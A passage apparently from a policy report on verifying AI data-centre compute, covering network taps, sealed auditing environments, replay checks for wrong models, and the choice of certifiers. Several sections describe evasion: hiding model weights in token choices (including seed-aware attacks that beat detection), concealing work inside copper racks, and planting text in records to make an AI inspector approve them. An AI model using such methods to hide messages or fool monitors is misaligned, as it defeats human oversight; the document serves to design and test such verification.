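Supply could be a greater obstacle than cost. At one optical circuit switch for every 256 GPUs, the 15 million H100-equivalents that Cankaya assumes exist would need about 58,600 switches, rising to 390,600 if the stock grows to 100 million. Manufacturers made about 10,000 switches in 2023, and he cites an industry forecast of just over 50,000 a year by 2029. He would therefore start with taps at the edge, add storage taps within months or a year, and introduce compute taps over several years unless the need was urgent.

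### Traffic that never reaches an optical tap

A tap on the cables between groups of servers misses whatever the chips exchange inside each group. How much an operator could hide there depends on how many chips the group contains.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs with copper that can carry 130 terabytes per second. Its 13.5 terabytes of fast memory can hold 16 copies of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, at 810 gigabytes each. An operator could load a declared model and then use it for secret work without sending anything over the optical compute links. Storage taps would record the loading but not how the operator later used the model.

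A large training run would be harder to hide in such racks. The plan by Baker and colleagues is meant to catch work on thousands of chips, and one of these racks has only 72. If the operator joined many racks, the racks would have to exchange gradients over optical cables, where taps could sample them. But racks are growing. Nvidia plans an NVL576, and Cankaya thinks one could train a model that would count as state of the art in early 2026, though he does not estimate how long that would take.

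Google's TPU pods already have this problem. A pod can contain more than 9,000 chips, which Cankaya thinks is enough for even the most demanding training runs. If the verifier tapped only the links between pods, an entire run could finish without any gradients crossing a tap.

Tapping inside the pod is difficult too. Neighbouring TPUs are connected by copper. Longer links send light both ways through a single fibre at the same wavelength, and the parts that separate the two directions absorb some of it. The pod's own optical switches use up much of the remaining optical power budget. Google could replace these links with ordinary two-fibre ones, but it would need twice as many optical switches unless the new links were faster. Without such changes, a verifier would have to rely on taps at the storage network and the edge to detect the dataset coming in and the model going out.

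### Encryption between chips

A tap can copy encrypted traffic as easily as unencrypted traffic, but the sampled tensors will look like random numbers, so the verifier cannot compare them with a replay until somebody decrypts them.

Most advanced AI systems do not yet encrypt the traffic between their chips. According to Cankaya, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's Instinct chips leave it unencrypted. Nvidia, by contrast, plans to extend confidential computing across its processors and the NVLink connections between its GPUs. Earlier versions of Nvidia's confidential computing slowed data transfers, and Cankaya does not expect efficient encryption throughout the network before the Rubin generation of chips.

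As at the edge, the operator could save the encryption keys and hand them over later, unless confidential computing hid the keys from the operator. In that case, an agreement could require traffic on the tapped links to be unencrypted, but this would also make the data easier to steal. VIAVI's *Data Center Use Case Test Guide* warns that a hidden splitter on a fibre between data centres can expose everything the fibre carries. Inside the building, a thief would first have to get past the guards, so the operator might accept the risk there and keep encrypting traffic on the cables that leave the site.

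### Amodo Design's hashing tests

MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* credits two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo Design, with building prototypes that use physical taps. Amodo Design has also published detailed measurements of one part of the system in *Network Traffic Hashing*, which tested whether ordinary equipment could hash the traffic on a 400 Gb/s link at full speed.

The engineers used one server to generate traffic and another, with a 32-core AMD processor, to receive and hash it. Two of the three families of hash functions kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger. None kept up with 64-byte packets, though the large transfers in AI data centres mostly use packets of up to 9,000 bytes. The team had earlier tested Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, without live traffic. The card would take up much less space, but it reached only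 about 162 Gb/s because each packet had to pass through its memory twice.

A large server can hash one link, so hashing all 256 links of the 32-server group would take at least 256 more servers. Amodo Design concludes that covering 10,000 or more links will probably require FPGAs or custom chips. Cankaya's cost estimates assume FPGAs, whose speed he infers from published designs. Amodo Design had not yet tested an FPGA.

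Another difficulty is that the two faster families use a secret key held by the verifier and are not designed to resist forgery by someone who has that key. Cankaya wants the operator to recompute every hash to check that the tap is not leaking secrets, but the operator would need the key to do this. The verifier could release the key after the hashes are recorded, but the operator would then discover a leak only after it had happened. The third function, BLAKE3, needs no key but reached full speed only with 9,000-byte packets.

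In its status report, Amodo Design rates most of the engineering work for this approach as not started or not on track, according to *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for taps.

### On-chip records and power sensors

Security features on the chip could cover the traffic that optical taps miss. Aarne, in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes extending attestation and confidential computing from individual devices to a whole data centre, with cameras that reveal tampering. Chips could then sign statements about the code they were running, including work that stayed inside a copper-wired rack. But the verifier would have to trust chips that its rival may have made, and according to Baker and colleagues, scanning a finished chip to confirm that its circuits match the published design is an unsolved problem. Taps are easier to inspect because they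 are separate from the chips and much simpler, so they are better suited to verification between rival states. On-chip features suit a regulator that already trusts the manufacturer.

Power sensors also work on copper racks and TPU pods, and encryption does not stop them. But a power reading cannot identify a model or dataset, and using it to estimate the amount of computing depends on how efficiently the declared work should run. Suppose an operator declares a job on 10,000 chips that could run on 9,000. The operator could use the other 1,000 for secret work, and total power use might look normal. Baker and colleagues therefore want better ways to predict a job's efficiency and power use. Sampled tensors could expose the secret work if it crossed an optical link. A power reading would be more useful if the secret work stayed inside one rack and drew more electricity than the declared job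 should need.

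## How captured traffic becomes a report

A verifier that holds a hash from a tap can tell whether the operator later changed the data behind it, but not whether the computation was allowed. Suppose an agreement permits a data centre to run only approved models. The hash of an answer from a forbidden model looks like any other hash, and the operator will not hand over the answer because it may contain a customer's secrets. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which MIRI published as a working draft in 2026, proposes an auditing environment. This is a small sealed computing facility, preferably inside the operator's own data centre, that examines the data and releases only a result in a format both sides have agreed on. Nobody has built the whole system that the overview describes.

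### From a hash to a disclosure

The operator stores the data and keeps an index of what each group of hashes contains. An entry might state that 40 consecutive hashes cover the answer to one customer's request. The verifier does not have to believe the index, because the auditing environment checks it. An audit has six steps:

1. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice into the environment over a one-way link.
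2. The operator supplies the matching data, the index entries and the technical details needed to repeat the computation.
3. Computers in the environment hash the data and compare the results with the hashes from the tap.
4. They replay the computation with the declared model and input, and compare the output with the recorded one.
5. They check the work against the rules, for example whether the model is on the approved list.
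6. They compare their conclusions and, if these agree, release the result to both sides.

If the computers find nothing wrong, the result can be just a list of the hashes they checked. If they find a violation, the result identifies the hashes of the suspicious data without revealing the data.

An audit can also stop early. If the operator cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the audit. If the replay gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the model, someone may have recorded a technical detail wrongly, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the computers disagree, nothing leaves the environment and the two sides have to investigate.

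Cankaya wants at least three sets of computers from different suppliers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. In each set, a simple computer that its owner trusts sends the inputs to an ordinary GPU but withholds the output that the operator claimed. The GPU doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a tampered GPU can't fake a match without the claimed output.

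Nuclear inspectors have used a similar idea in a system called CIVET, which analyses radiation measurements from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed. CIVET is a precedent for limiting what inspectors see more than for the computing, because replaying an AI model takes far more complicated equipment than analysing a radiation measurement.

### How many records to check

If a share *p* of the records is false, one random check has a probability of 1 − *p* of missing them. The probability that *k* checks all miss is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so

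detection probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For the 3,200 checks and 0.1 percent of false records in the gateway example, this gives

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 1 − 0.04 = 96 percent

The formula does not include the total number of records, so the 3,200 checks work as well for a trillion records as for a million. Auditing a huge data centre therefore need not require a huge auditing environment. For 95 percent confidence, the verifier needs about 3/*p* checks, where *p* is the share of records that are false. If that share is 0.1 percent, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks.

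Cankaya assumes that a site with 200,000 GPUs handles about 17 billion requests a day, so even 0.1 percent is 17 million requests. Lowering the detection limit to 0.001 percent, or 170,000 requests, would take about 300,000 checks. Repeated audits also help catch an operator who keeps cheating. If the operator misreports 0.01 percent of its records every day, a single audit of 3,200 records has only a 27 percent chance of catching it, but ten daily audits have a combined chance of 96 percent.

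The formula assumes that the operator cannot predict or influence which hashes the verifier picks. If the operator knew, it could keep the forbidden work in data covered by the other hashes. The verifier therefore has to choose after it receives the hashes, and its method of choosing has to be secret or provably random.

It also assumes that every check of a false record detects it. If checks detect only half of the false records they examine, the effective share of false records falls from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, and 3,200 checks have an 80 percent chance of catching at least one, instead of 96 percent. Whether a check detects a false record depends mostly on the replay.

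### Why a replay can differ from the original

As with the gateway, the difficulty is that rounding depends on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 back to 100, and adding another 0.4 would change nothing. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 101. GPUs keep more digits, but a language model does billions of these operations for each token.

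The order depends on the type of GPU, the software, how many GPUs share the work, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the GPUs process together. A customer's answer can therefore change slightly with how many other people are asking questions at the same time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave one large model the same input 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

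Most rounding differences are too small to change a token. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. A verifier who regenerated the whole answer might therefore find that most of it differed from the original for an innocent reason.

The verifier can avoid this by feeding the recorded answer into the model and checking, at each position, which token the model would choose next. A disagreement at one position then doesn't affect later ones. Checking is also three to five times as fast as generating a new answer, because the GPU can process all positions at once.

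Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the verifier also has to reproduce the random choices. The software derives its random numbers from a starting number called a seed. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when the seed and model were the same.

### Detecting the wrong model

Karvonen and colleagues developed DiFR to help customers check that a cloud company is running the model it advertises. To choose each token, the software scores every possible token, adds random numbers derived from the seed, and picks the one with the highest total. If the recorded token differs from the verifier's pick, DiFR measures the gap between their totals. A small gap is probably due to rounding, but a large one is suspicious. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with the gaps in honest work.

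The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters (a model's internal numbers), using 2,000 prompts and about a million output tokens for each of nine setups. Some setups were honest but used different GPUs or software. In others, they deliberately changed something, such as storing each parameter in only 4 bits, which saves money but can make the answers worse.

The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. Each figure is the probability that an altered batch of tokens looks more suspicious than an unaltered one, so 50 percent is no better than chance.

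| What the researchers changed | With 300 tokens | With 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The seed | 100% | 100% |
| Parameters stored with 4 bits | 99.9% | 100% |
| Intermediate results stored with 8 bits | 92% | 100% |
| Slightly more randomness in choosing tokens | 56% | 77% |

The last change was hard to detect because the honest runs used for comparison included different kinds of GPU, and the differences between the GPUs hid it. At a false-alarm rate below 1 percent, DiFR was no better than chance at detecting the change. When the verifier used the same GPUs and software as the operator, DiFR detected even this change within a few thousand tokens. If an agreement requires sensitive checks, it would therefore help to put the operator's type of GPU in the auditing environment.

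DiFR is well suited to detecting an operator who consistently runs the wrong model, but less suited to finding one forbidden answer among many honest ones, because its average over ten thousand tokens covers about 20 answers of 500 tokens each. The sampling formula, however, assumes that a check can determine whether a *single* record is false.

A second version needs far less text. The operator saves a compressed copy of the model's activations as the model runs, and the verifier compares this with the activations from the replay. Two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit parameters. But the verifier cannot use this version to confirm that the model chose the words, because the operator could write any text, run it through the approved model afterwards and save matching activations. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using both versions for critical applications.

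Replaying 3,200 answers of 500 tokens once would cost less than $20 in computing, at the rate of a few dollars per million tokens that Karvonen and colleagues give for running a modern model. Guards and duplicate equipment would cost far more. The tests did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one propose tokens. DiFR would need extra records to check it.

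### How much an operator could hide in its choice of words

Even when running the right model, a dishonest operator can hide a message in which plausible tokens are chosen. This was the largest leak the gateway left. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied the case where a hacker has taken over an AI company's server and wants to send out the model's weights (most of its parameters) inside ordinary answers to customers.

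They generated answers to 500 prompts with four models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. For each token, their program estimates how likely honest rounding differences are to produce it. It treats an improbable token as more dangerous if the token is far down the model's list of candidates. They then calculated the most data a hacker could hide in the tokens the program accepts. A hacker can hide one bit at a position where the program accepts two tokens, and nothing where it accepts only one.

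For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the checks cut the information that a hacker could send to less than 0.5 percent of what it would be without them. By one estimate, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a company that sends out a terabyte of text a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The estimate assumes accurate logs, a trustworthy verification server, secret random selection and no other way to get data out of the building. Under an agreement between states, the taps would have to provide the logs and the guards would have to block the other routes.

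A 200-fold slowdown is less reassuring for a very large data centre. It leaves just under 0.1 hidden bits per token, about the rate assumed in the gateway estimate of 2.3 days for a 1-terabyte model. That estimate is much shorter because 200,000 GPUs at full speed would send out over 100 terabytes of text a day.

### Progress towards exact replay

If a replay gave exactly the same numbers as the original, the verifier would not need to tolerate these differences. Since 2025, researchers have found several ways to get closer to an exact match.

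Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the same model, software and type of GPU, these kernels produce identical results, so the verifier can test whether the two outputs are equal. But the operator has to use the kernels for its daily work. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary where companies use several types of GPU and their own software. Another system, Verde, fixes the order of operations and uses more precise arithmetic to get identical results on several kinds of Nvidia GPU.

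Cankaya would let the operator keep most of its own software and record the conditions of each computation: the type of GPU, the exact weights, how the GPUs divided the work, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number. A program in the auditing environment can then reproduce the original order of the additions, and therefore the same rounding errors, even on another type of processor. The operator would have to avoid operations whose order depends on which processor finishes first, because no record of the settings could reproduce them.

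He has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small model, with a program he did not design to be fast. How well it would work for the largest models is an engineering question, and speed matters less if the verifier samples only a few thousand records.

The network traffic also has to match. An operating system can divide the same answer into packets differently each time, which changes the hashes even if every token is identical. The operator must either store the traffic as it was sent or use networking software that always divides an answer the same way.

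### What the verifier learns

Outside the auditing environment, the verifier has the hashes, the times it received them and the results of the audits. The operator can also publish a version of its index with general labels, such as "answer" or "file download". The labels let the verifier choose what kind of record to examine, but they reveal how the data centre divides its time.

The results could reveal more than the operator intends. *Agentic Witnessing*, a proposal Cankaya cites, restricts an automated inspector to four answers: true, false, unsure and error. Each answer can carry up to two bits, so 3,200 answers could carry 6,400 bits, or 800 bytes. That is tiny compared with a 1-terabyte model but enough to describe an important design choice. The two sides therefore have to agree on the questions as well as the form of the answers. Reporting one combined result for the whole audit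 would reveal much less.

The operator probably worries most about the verifier's own equipment, which would handle the operator's model weights, customers' prompts and training data, and which the verifier could program. The equipment could signal by deliberately giving a wrong answer, because the computers would then disagree and nothing would be released. Each such failure conveys one bit, so 128 of them could reveal a typical encryption key. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a maximum number of failures and to investigate if there are more.

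He thinks that even a few leaked bits could matter here, whereas the taps only have to keep leaks small. But the auditing environment may be as small as three racks, which are much easier to shield and guard than a whole data centre. If every site has its own, confidential data never has to leave, even encrypted. Sharing one between sites leaves fewer places to guard, but the operator has to transport its confidential data.

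A zero-knowledge proof might eventually make the verifier's equipment unnecessary. It is a mathematical proof that a computation gave a certain result, and it does not reveal the private data that went in. With a system called zkLLM, proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 800 seconds on one GPU. Karvonen and colleagues relay an estimate of 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens and call such proofs impractical. Cankaya is more optimistic, mostly because the estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, while a verifier who already has the recorded answer can have all the tokens proved in one pass.

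He calculates that 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 answers a day, enough to rule out with 95 percent confidence that more than 0.028 percent of answers are false. This is promising, but the proofs use whole-number arithmetic, which does not reproduce a GPU's rounding. He has a way to imitate that rounding, but fitting it into a proof is an unsolved problem.

### How long to keep customers' data

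The verifier has good reason to want the data kept for a long time, because programs for recognising forbidden work will improve. An operator who hides something today cannot know what those programs will be able to detect in two years. Cankaya counts this as an advantage of keeping the data and examining it later. But the data includes people's medical questions, companies' plans and everything else customers type into a chatbot. The longer the operator keeps it, the more a hacker could steal and the more a court or police force could demand.

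Laws differ on whether such data should be kept or deleted. A US government memorandum required federal civilian agencies to keep complete copies of network traffic for 72 hours at its highest level of logging. In May 2026, the government replaced it with a rule based on each agency's risks. These rules concern the agencies' own security and do not permit an AI company to store its customers' prompts for a foreign inspector. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and often lets people have it erased. It makes an exception when EU or national law requires a company to keep the data, so European governments would probably have to pass laws requiring companies to do so.

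Erasure would also create a loophole. An operator who deletes a customer's conversation can no longer produce the data that matches its hash, which would normally count as a failed audit. If the agreement excused every deletion a customer requested, the operator could run forbidden work for a friendly customer who then asked for the data to be erased.

A fixed audit period would avoid this. The operator could keep everything for, say, a week while the verifier chooses its sample, and honour deletion requests afterwards. Random sampling works just as well within a week as within a year. The verifier could no longer re-examine old records with better programs, except for any sample that both sides agreed to lock away.

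### Can the verifier trust an alarm?

Automated inspectors could raise so many false alarms that people would dismiss the real ones. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as cheating, and mentions the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. But if faults are common, a cheat who gets caught can blame a malfunction.

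*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) replayed honest answers from four models and found that 41 to 87 percent of them had at least one token that didn't match the replay. If the verifier treated every mismatch as an alarm, an audit of 3,200 honest answers would produce between 1,300 and 2,800 false alarms, and an operator who misreported 0.1 percent of its records would add only about three alarms to that total.

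Counting only the most suspicious tokens still produces false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues give their false-alarm rate as below 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. At 1 percent per token, an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain five false alarms on average. At 0.01 percent, about one such answer in 20 would contain one. They left open how to combine the results for many tokens. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues triggered the alarm at the first token in the most dangerous category, it went off in 98 to 100 percent of series of 250 honest answers.

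Their own test accumulates evidence over many answers. They first measure how often honest answers contain mismatches of different sizes, and raise an alarm only if mismatches in later answers exceed those rates by enough. They set the limits so that the chance of any false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts. The test raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulated honest series for each model. When an attacker did not know the seed, the test detected the hidden message after a median of 6 to 14 answers.

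Attackers who knew the seed could imitate honest mismatches much better. An operator would normally know its own seeds, so this case is more relevant to an agreement between states. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test missed every such attack within 250 answers, at rates of up to 0.03 hidden bits per token. At the highest rate, 200,000 busy GPUs could send out a 1-terabyte model in about eight days. More answers might expose the attack, but only if it raises mismatches above the honest rate. The guarantee against false alarms also holds only while the model, equipment and mix of prompts stay the same, so the verifier would have to measure the honest rates again after each important change.

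Judging the purpose of a computation is harder still. Cankaya points to an inspector, built by Hausenloy and Li from Anthropic's model Claude, that used readings such as power and temperature to tell training from inference. To enforce a rule against fraud, a similar program would have to interpret conversations. The operator could also plant text in the records instructing the inspector to approve them. Anthropic's tool Clio summarises how customers use Claude and can reveal coordinated misuse, but Anthropic has deliberately not connected it to automatic enforcement, a precaution that would be sensible for a treaty too.

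An alarm should therefore start an inquiry. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical faults before they rely on it, and to agree on steps that reveal more information until they can attribute a mismatch to error or malice. He leaves the choice of steps to negotiators. A natural one is to repeat the replay on another machine. A mismatch caused by a random fault in the auditing equipment should then disappear, but one caused by a false record will recur, as will one caused by an innocent difference in the operator's setup. When Karvonen and colleagues tested five public providers of one Llama model, two of those that diverged from the reference were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explained much of the difference.

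The verifier can also watch whether alarms become more frequent. Suppose accidental faults cause an alarm in 0.1 percent of checks. An audit of 3,200 records would then produce about three alarms if the operator is honest and about six if it also misreports 0.1 percent of records, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over ten audits, the totals would be about 32 and 64, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance.

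## Who could serve as an independent certifier

When an audit raises 64 alarms where 32 would be normal, somebody still has to sign a conclusion that other people accept. The engineers who design taps have mostly not said who that would be. Nvidia has tried vouching for chips it sold, but the Megaspeed investigation shows the problem with that. The other candidates are international inspectors, private auditors, evaluators who work inside AI companies, and rival states that inspect each other.

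### What makes a certificate believable

Suppose a certificate states that 10,000 H100s stayed in a data centre in Johor throughout March and that nobody used them for an undeclared training run. Before relying on it, an official in Washington or Beijing would want to know whether the certifier depends on the operator for its income or appointment. The official would also ask what evidence the certifier saw, since a count of installed chips is weak evidence if nobody opened the boxes, and whether the certifier's staff could recognise a training run in that evidence.

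The operator will ask whether its secrets are safe with the certifier. If they aren't, it has a respectable reason to refuse access.

A certifier's refusal to sign must also have consequences. If a data centre can keep buying chips and serving customers without a certificate, it has little reason to accept an inspection.

These requirements conflict, because the people who best understand a cluster of Blackwell chips mostly work for Nvidia or its customers, and a certifier who sees more evidence can also leak more. The four candidates differ a good deal in how they are funded and appointed.

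| Certifier | Who appoints it | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|
| International inspectors | An international body, though the inspected state can reject individuals | Member states |
| Private auditors | Usually the company they audit | Usually the same company |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | The company, unless a law changes this | Depends on the arrangement |
| Rival states | Each state appoints its own inspectors | Mostly each state |

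### International inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Each country declares its material, and plant operators keep accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they count, weigh and sample on site. They leave seals and cameras behind to show whether anyone has touched the material between visits.

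International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do not depend on a nuclear plant's operator, who neither chooses nor pays them. The country's government has more influence over them, because it can reject individual inspectors. Iran used this right in 2023 to exclude several of the most experienced.

If a country refuses to admit inspectors, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can report it to the UN Security Council. The board did so in 1993, after North Korea kept inspectors out of two sites, but North Korea went on to test a nuclear weapon in 2006. A similar body for AI would have even less leverage over the United States or China, since each can veto the Council's resolutions.

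Inspectors can also miss things. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found no diversion of nuclear material. Meanwhile, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at a complex they were visiting. The agency's members responded in 1997 with a protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. An international body that issues a wrong certificate usually loses credibility, and its members may rewrite its powers.

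Chips are easier to count than nuclear material because each advanced chip can be identified by its own key, whereas a plant that processes tonnes of powder or liquid always has some measurement error. But it is much harder to check what someone has done with a chip, because a GPU that has finished a forbidden training run looks like any other GPU. Enriched uranium can leave particles on surfaces for years, and inspectors collect them with a cotton cloth.

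Inspectors also have less time to detect misuse of chips than diversion of nuclear material. The IAEA aims to detect within about a month the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, which it treats as roughly enough for a bomb, because making a weapon from it would take weeks. A data centre can switch to forbidden work in minutes and switch back before inspectors arrive. Inspectors therefore also need a record of what happened between visits, which network taps could provide.

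A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to switch off their chips if the treaty's technical body decides that it cannot verify what the chips are doing. Inspectors on site, or another approved method, would then confirm that the chips stay off. Once a chip is off, a seal can show that nobody has used it, as with plutonium in a vault.

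Under this rule, being refused a certificate has an immediate consequence, so a country that wants to keep its chatbots running has a reason to cooperate. But somebody must still make a defiant state switch off its chips. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that seals and video surveillance help detect violators but need enforcement behind them.

The IAEA is also a weaker precedent because it mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, decide which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. An agreement on AI would have to start with the countries that have the most chips.

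Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between Washington and Moscow, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They could check departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. A gateway on a data centre's outside cables would check data in a similar way.

New START, in force from 2011 to February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design, so the owner revealed little besides the number. But 18 visits a year would be too few to check data centres reliably. If a country declared 100 sites and cheated at one, inspectors who visited 18 different sites at random would have an 18 percent chance of visiting that one in a given year, and they would still have to recognise the violation. If every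 site had taps, inspectors could concentrate on the seals and cables.

### Private auditors

Illinois has gone further than any other US state in requiring outside checks on AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to such state laws. From 2028, the law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

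The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks and is following it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and can choose a more lenient one next year.

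An auditor may be less independent if it also sells other services to the company it audits. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the following year after its accounts proved false. The Illinois rule on financial interests may not cover an auditor who hopes to sell the developer other services later.

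The law is stronger on access, since it lets auditors see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may require them to read the material on its premises without copying it or taking notes. This resembles the sealed auditing environment, but with people, who remember what they read, in place of computers.

None of this requires anyone to verify where chips are or what a data centre computes. Computing power appears in the Act only in the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Act would not cover Megaspeed if the company only rented out chips, however many it had.

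The threshold could still make data-centre records relevant. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 10,000 of them would take about 290 days to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer that trained a model on those chips for 350 days but reported only 200 could leave the model out of its safety plan. An auditor could detect this from job records or network-tap data, but the Act does not require the auditor to check. The plan must also cover how the developer adopts national and international standards, so a future standard for monitoring chips might become part of the audit.

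A developer that gets a bad report can keep training and selling models. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and the state's attorney general can sue it for breaking the underlying rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who wrongly approves a developer, although other laws might.

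California's AB 1405 will require auditors who check AI companies' compliance with state law to join a public registry from 2029. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026 together with SB 813, which sets rules for organisations that assess AI models, according to CIO Dive. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules for auditors in full. For example, an auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work or assign someone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the audited company in a responsible role on the matter under audit.

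An auditor's report must describe any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. Under such a rule, Nvidia would have had to mention the inspections that Megaspeed blocked.

Registration is weak evidence of competence. Auditors describe their own services and methods, and the registry must include a notice that California does not endorse them. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards in place of some of the rules. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can refer the case to the attorney general and, after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem, remove it from the registry. An auditor that follows the rules but reaches the wrong conclusion could keep its registration.

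The registry also does not require AI companies to hire anyone. An analysis by the California State Assembly in July found that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent audits. An article on the California State Senate's website describes the system the two bills create as voluntary.

AB 1405 covers audits of the controls that an AI model or system needs to comply with *state* law. The rules on where chips may go are federal, so AB 1405 doesn't cover audits of chip location either. For example, a firm could certify that 10,000 GPUs were in Johor without registering in California.

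That gap will matter if the Chip Security Act becomes law, because exporters could then choose on-site audits over timing signals, and someone would have to carry out the audits. The Commerce Department could adopt California's rules on conflicts of interest and missing evidence. It could also appoint the auditors itself, so that no exporter could pick a friendly one, and pay them from a levy on exporters. Illinois already charges developers for the cost of administering its Act. A levy of $10 on each of a million exported chips would pay for 50 auditors at $200,000 a year, including travel.

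### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. An evaluator who is there every day can learn things that an annual auditor would miss, such as a project left out of the documents.

Evaluators of this kind usually study how models behave, but they could also help check how a company uses its chips. An evaluator with access to the software that assigns work to GPUs could compare the list of jobs with the training runs the company has declared. The company controls that software and could hide a job, but hashes from a network tap would make this harder. The evaluator would need to understand networks as well as models, or bring in someone who did.

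Independence is the main difficulty. An evaluator working under a voluntary pledge needs the company's permission to continue evaluating, and probably to publish anything. The company can also release a model that the evaluator refuses to approve.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for giving outside testers more power. According to The Decoder's summary of his proposals, qualified third parties would have to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei compares this to the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks aircraft.

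The FAA also shows the risk of using certifiers who work too closely with a company. It lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers do certification work on its behalf, and Boeing's employees did so for the 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. Outside evaluators would not be the AI company's employees, but they would still need a way to report directly to the government.

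The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives outside auditors a weaker role. Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The auditor assesses whether the company's safety controls work and reports to a committee of the company's board.

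Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore presumably choose its own auditor and method. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problem the auditor finds, but the accord sets no penalty if the company doesn't, or if the auditor is wrong. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later.

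Nvidia has signed the accord, but this does not extend it to Nvidia's customers' data centres. The accord's controls concern what AI models can do and whether they behave as intended, so an auditor could approve all of Nvidia's controls without checking where its GPUs had gone.

### Rival states without a referee

New START relied on American and Russian inspectors rather than a neutral inspectorate. The inspectors reported to their own governments, and each government decided for itself whether the other was complying.

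The tap designs suit an arrangement in which rival states check each other, because Cankaya meant them for two sides that have no computers they both trust. The states don't have to agree on a neutral organisation or wait for one to hire enough engineers. Each has a strong reason to employ competent people, because a state that wrongly clears its rival endangers itself.

A favourable certificate from a rival would also be unusually believable. If Chinese inspectors confirmed that American data centres were complying with a limit, other countries would have little reason to suspect them of favouring the United States, unless both countries were breaking the agreement and had decided to keep quiet. An accusation from a rival would be less believable, because the rival may want an excuse to leave the agreement. A country without its own inspectors would then have to decide whether to believe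 the accuser or the accused.

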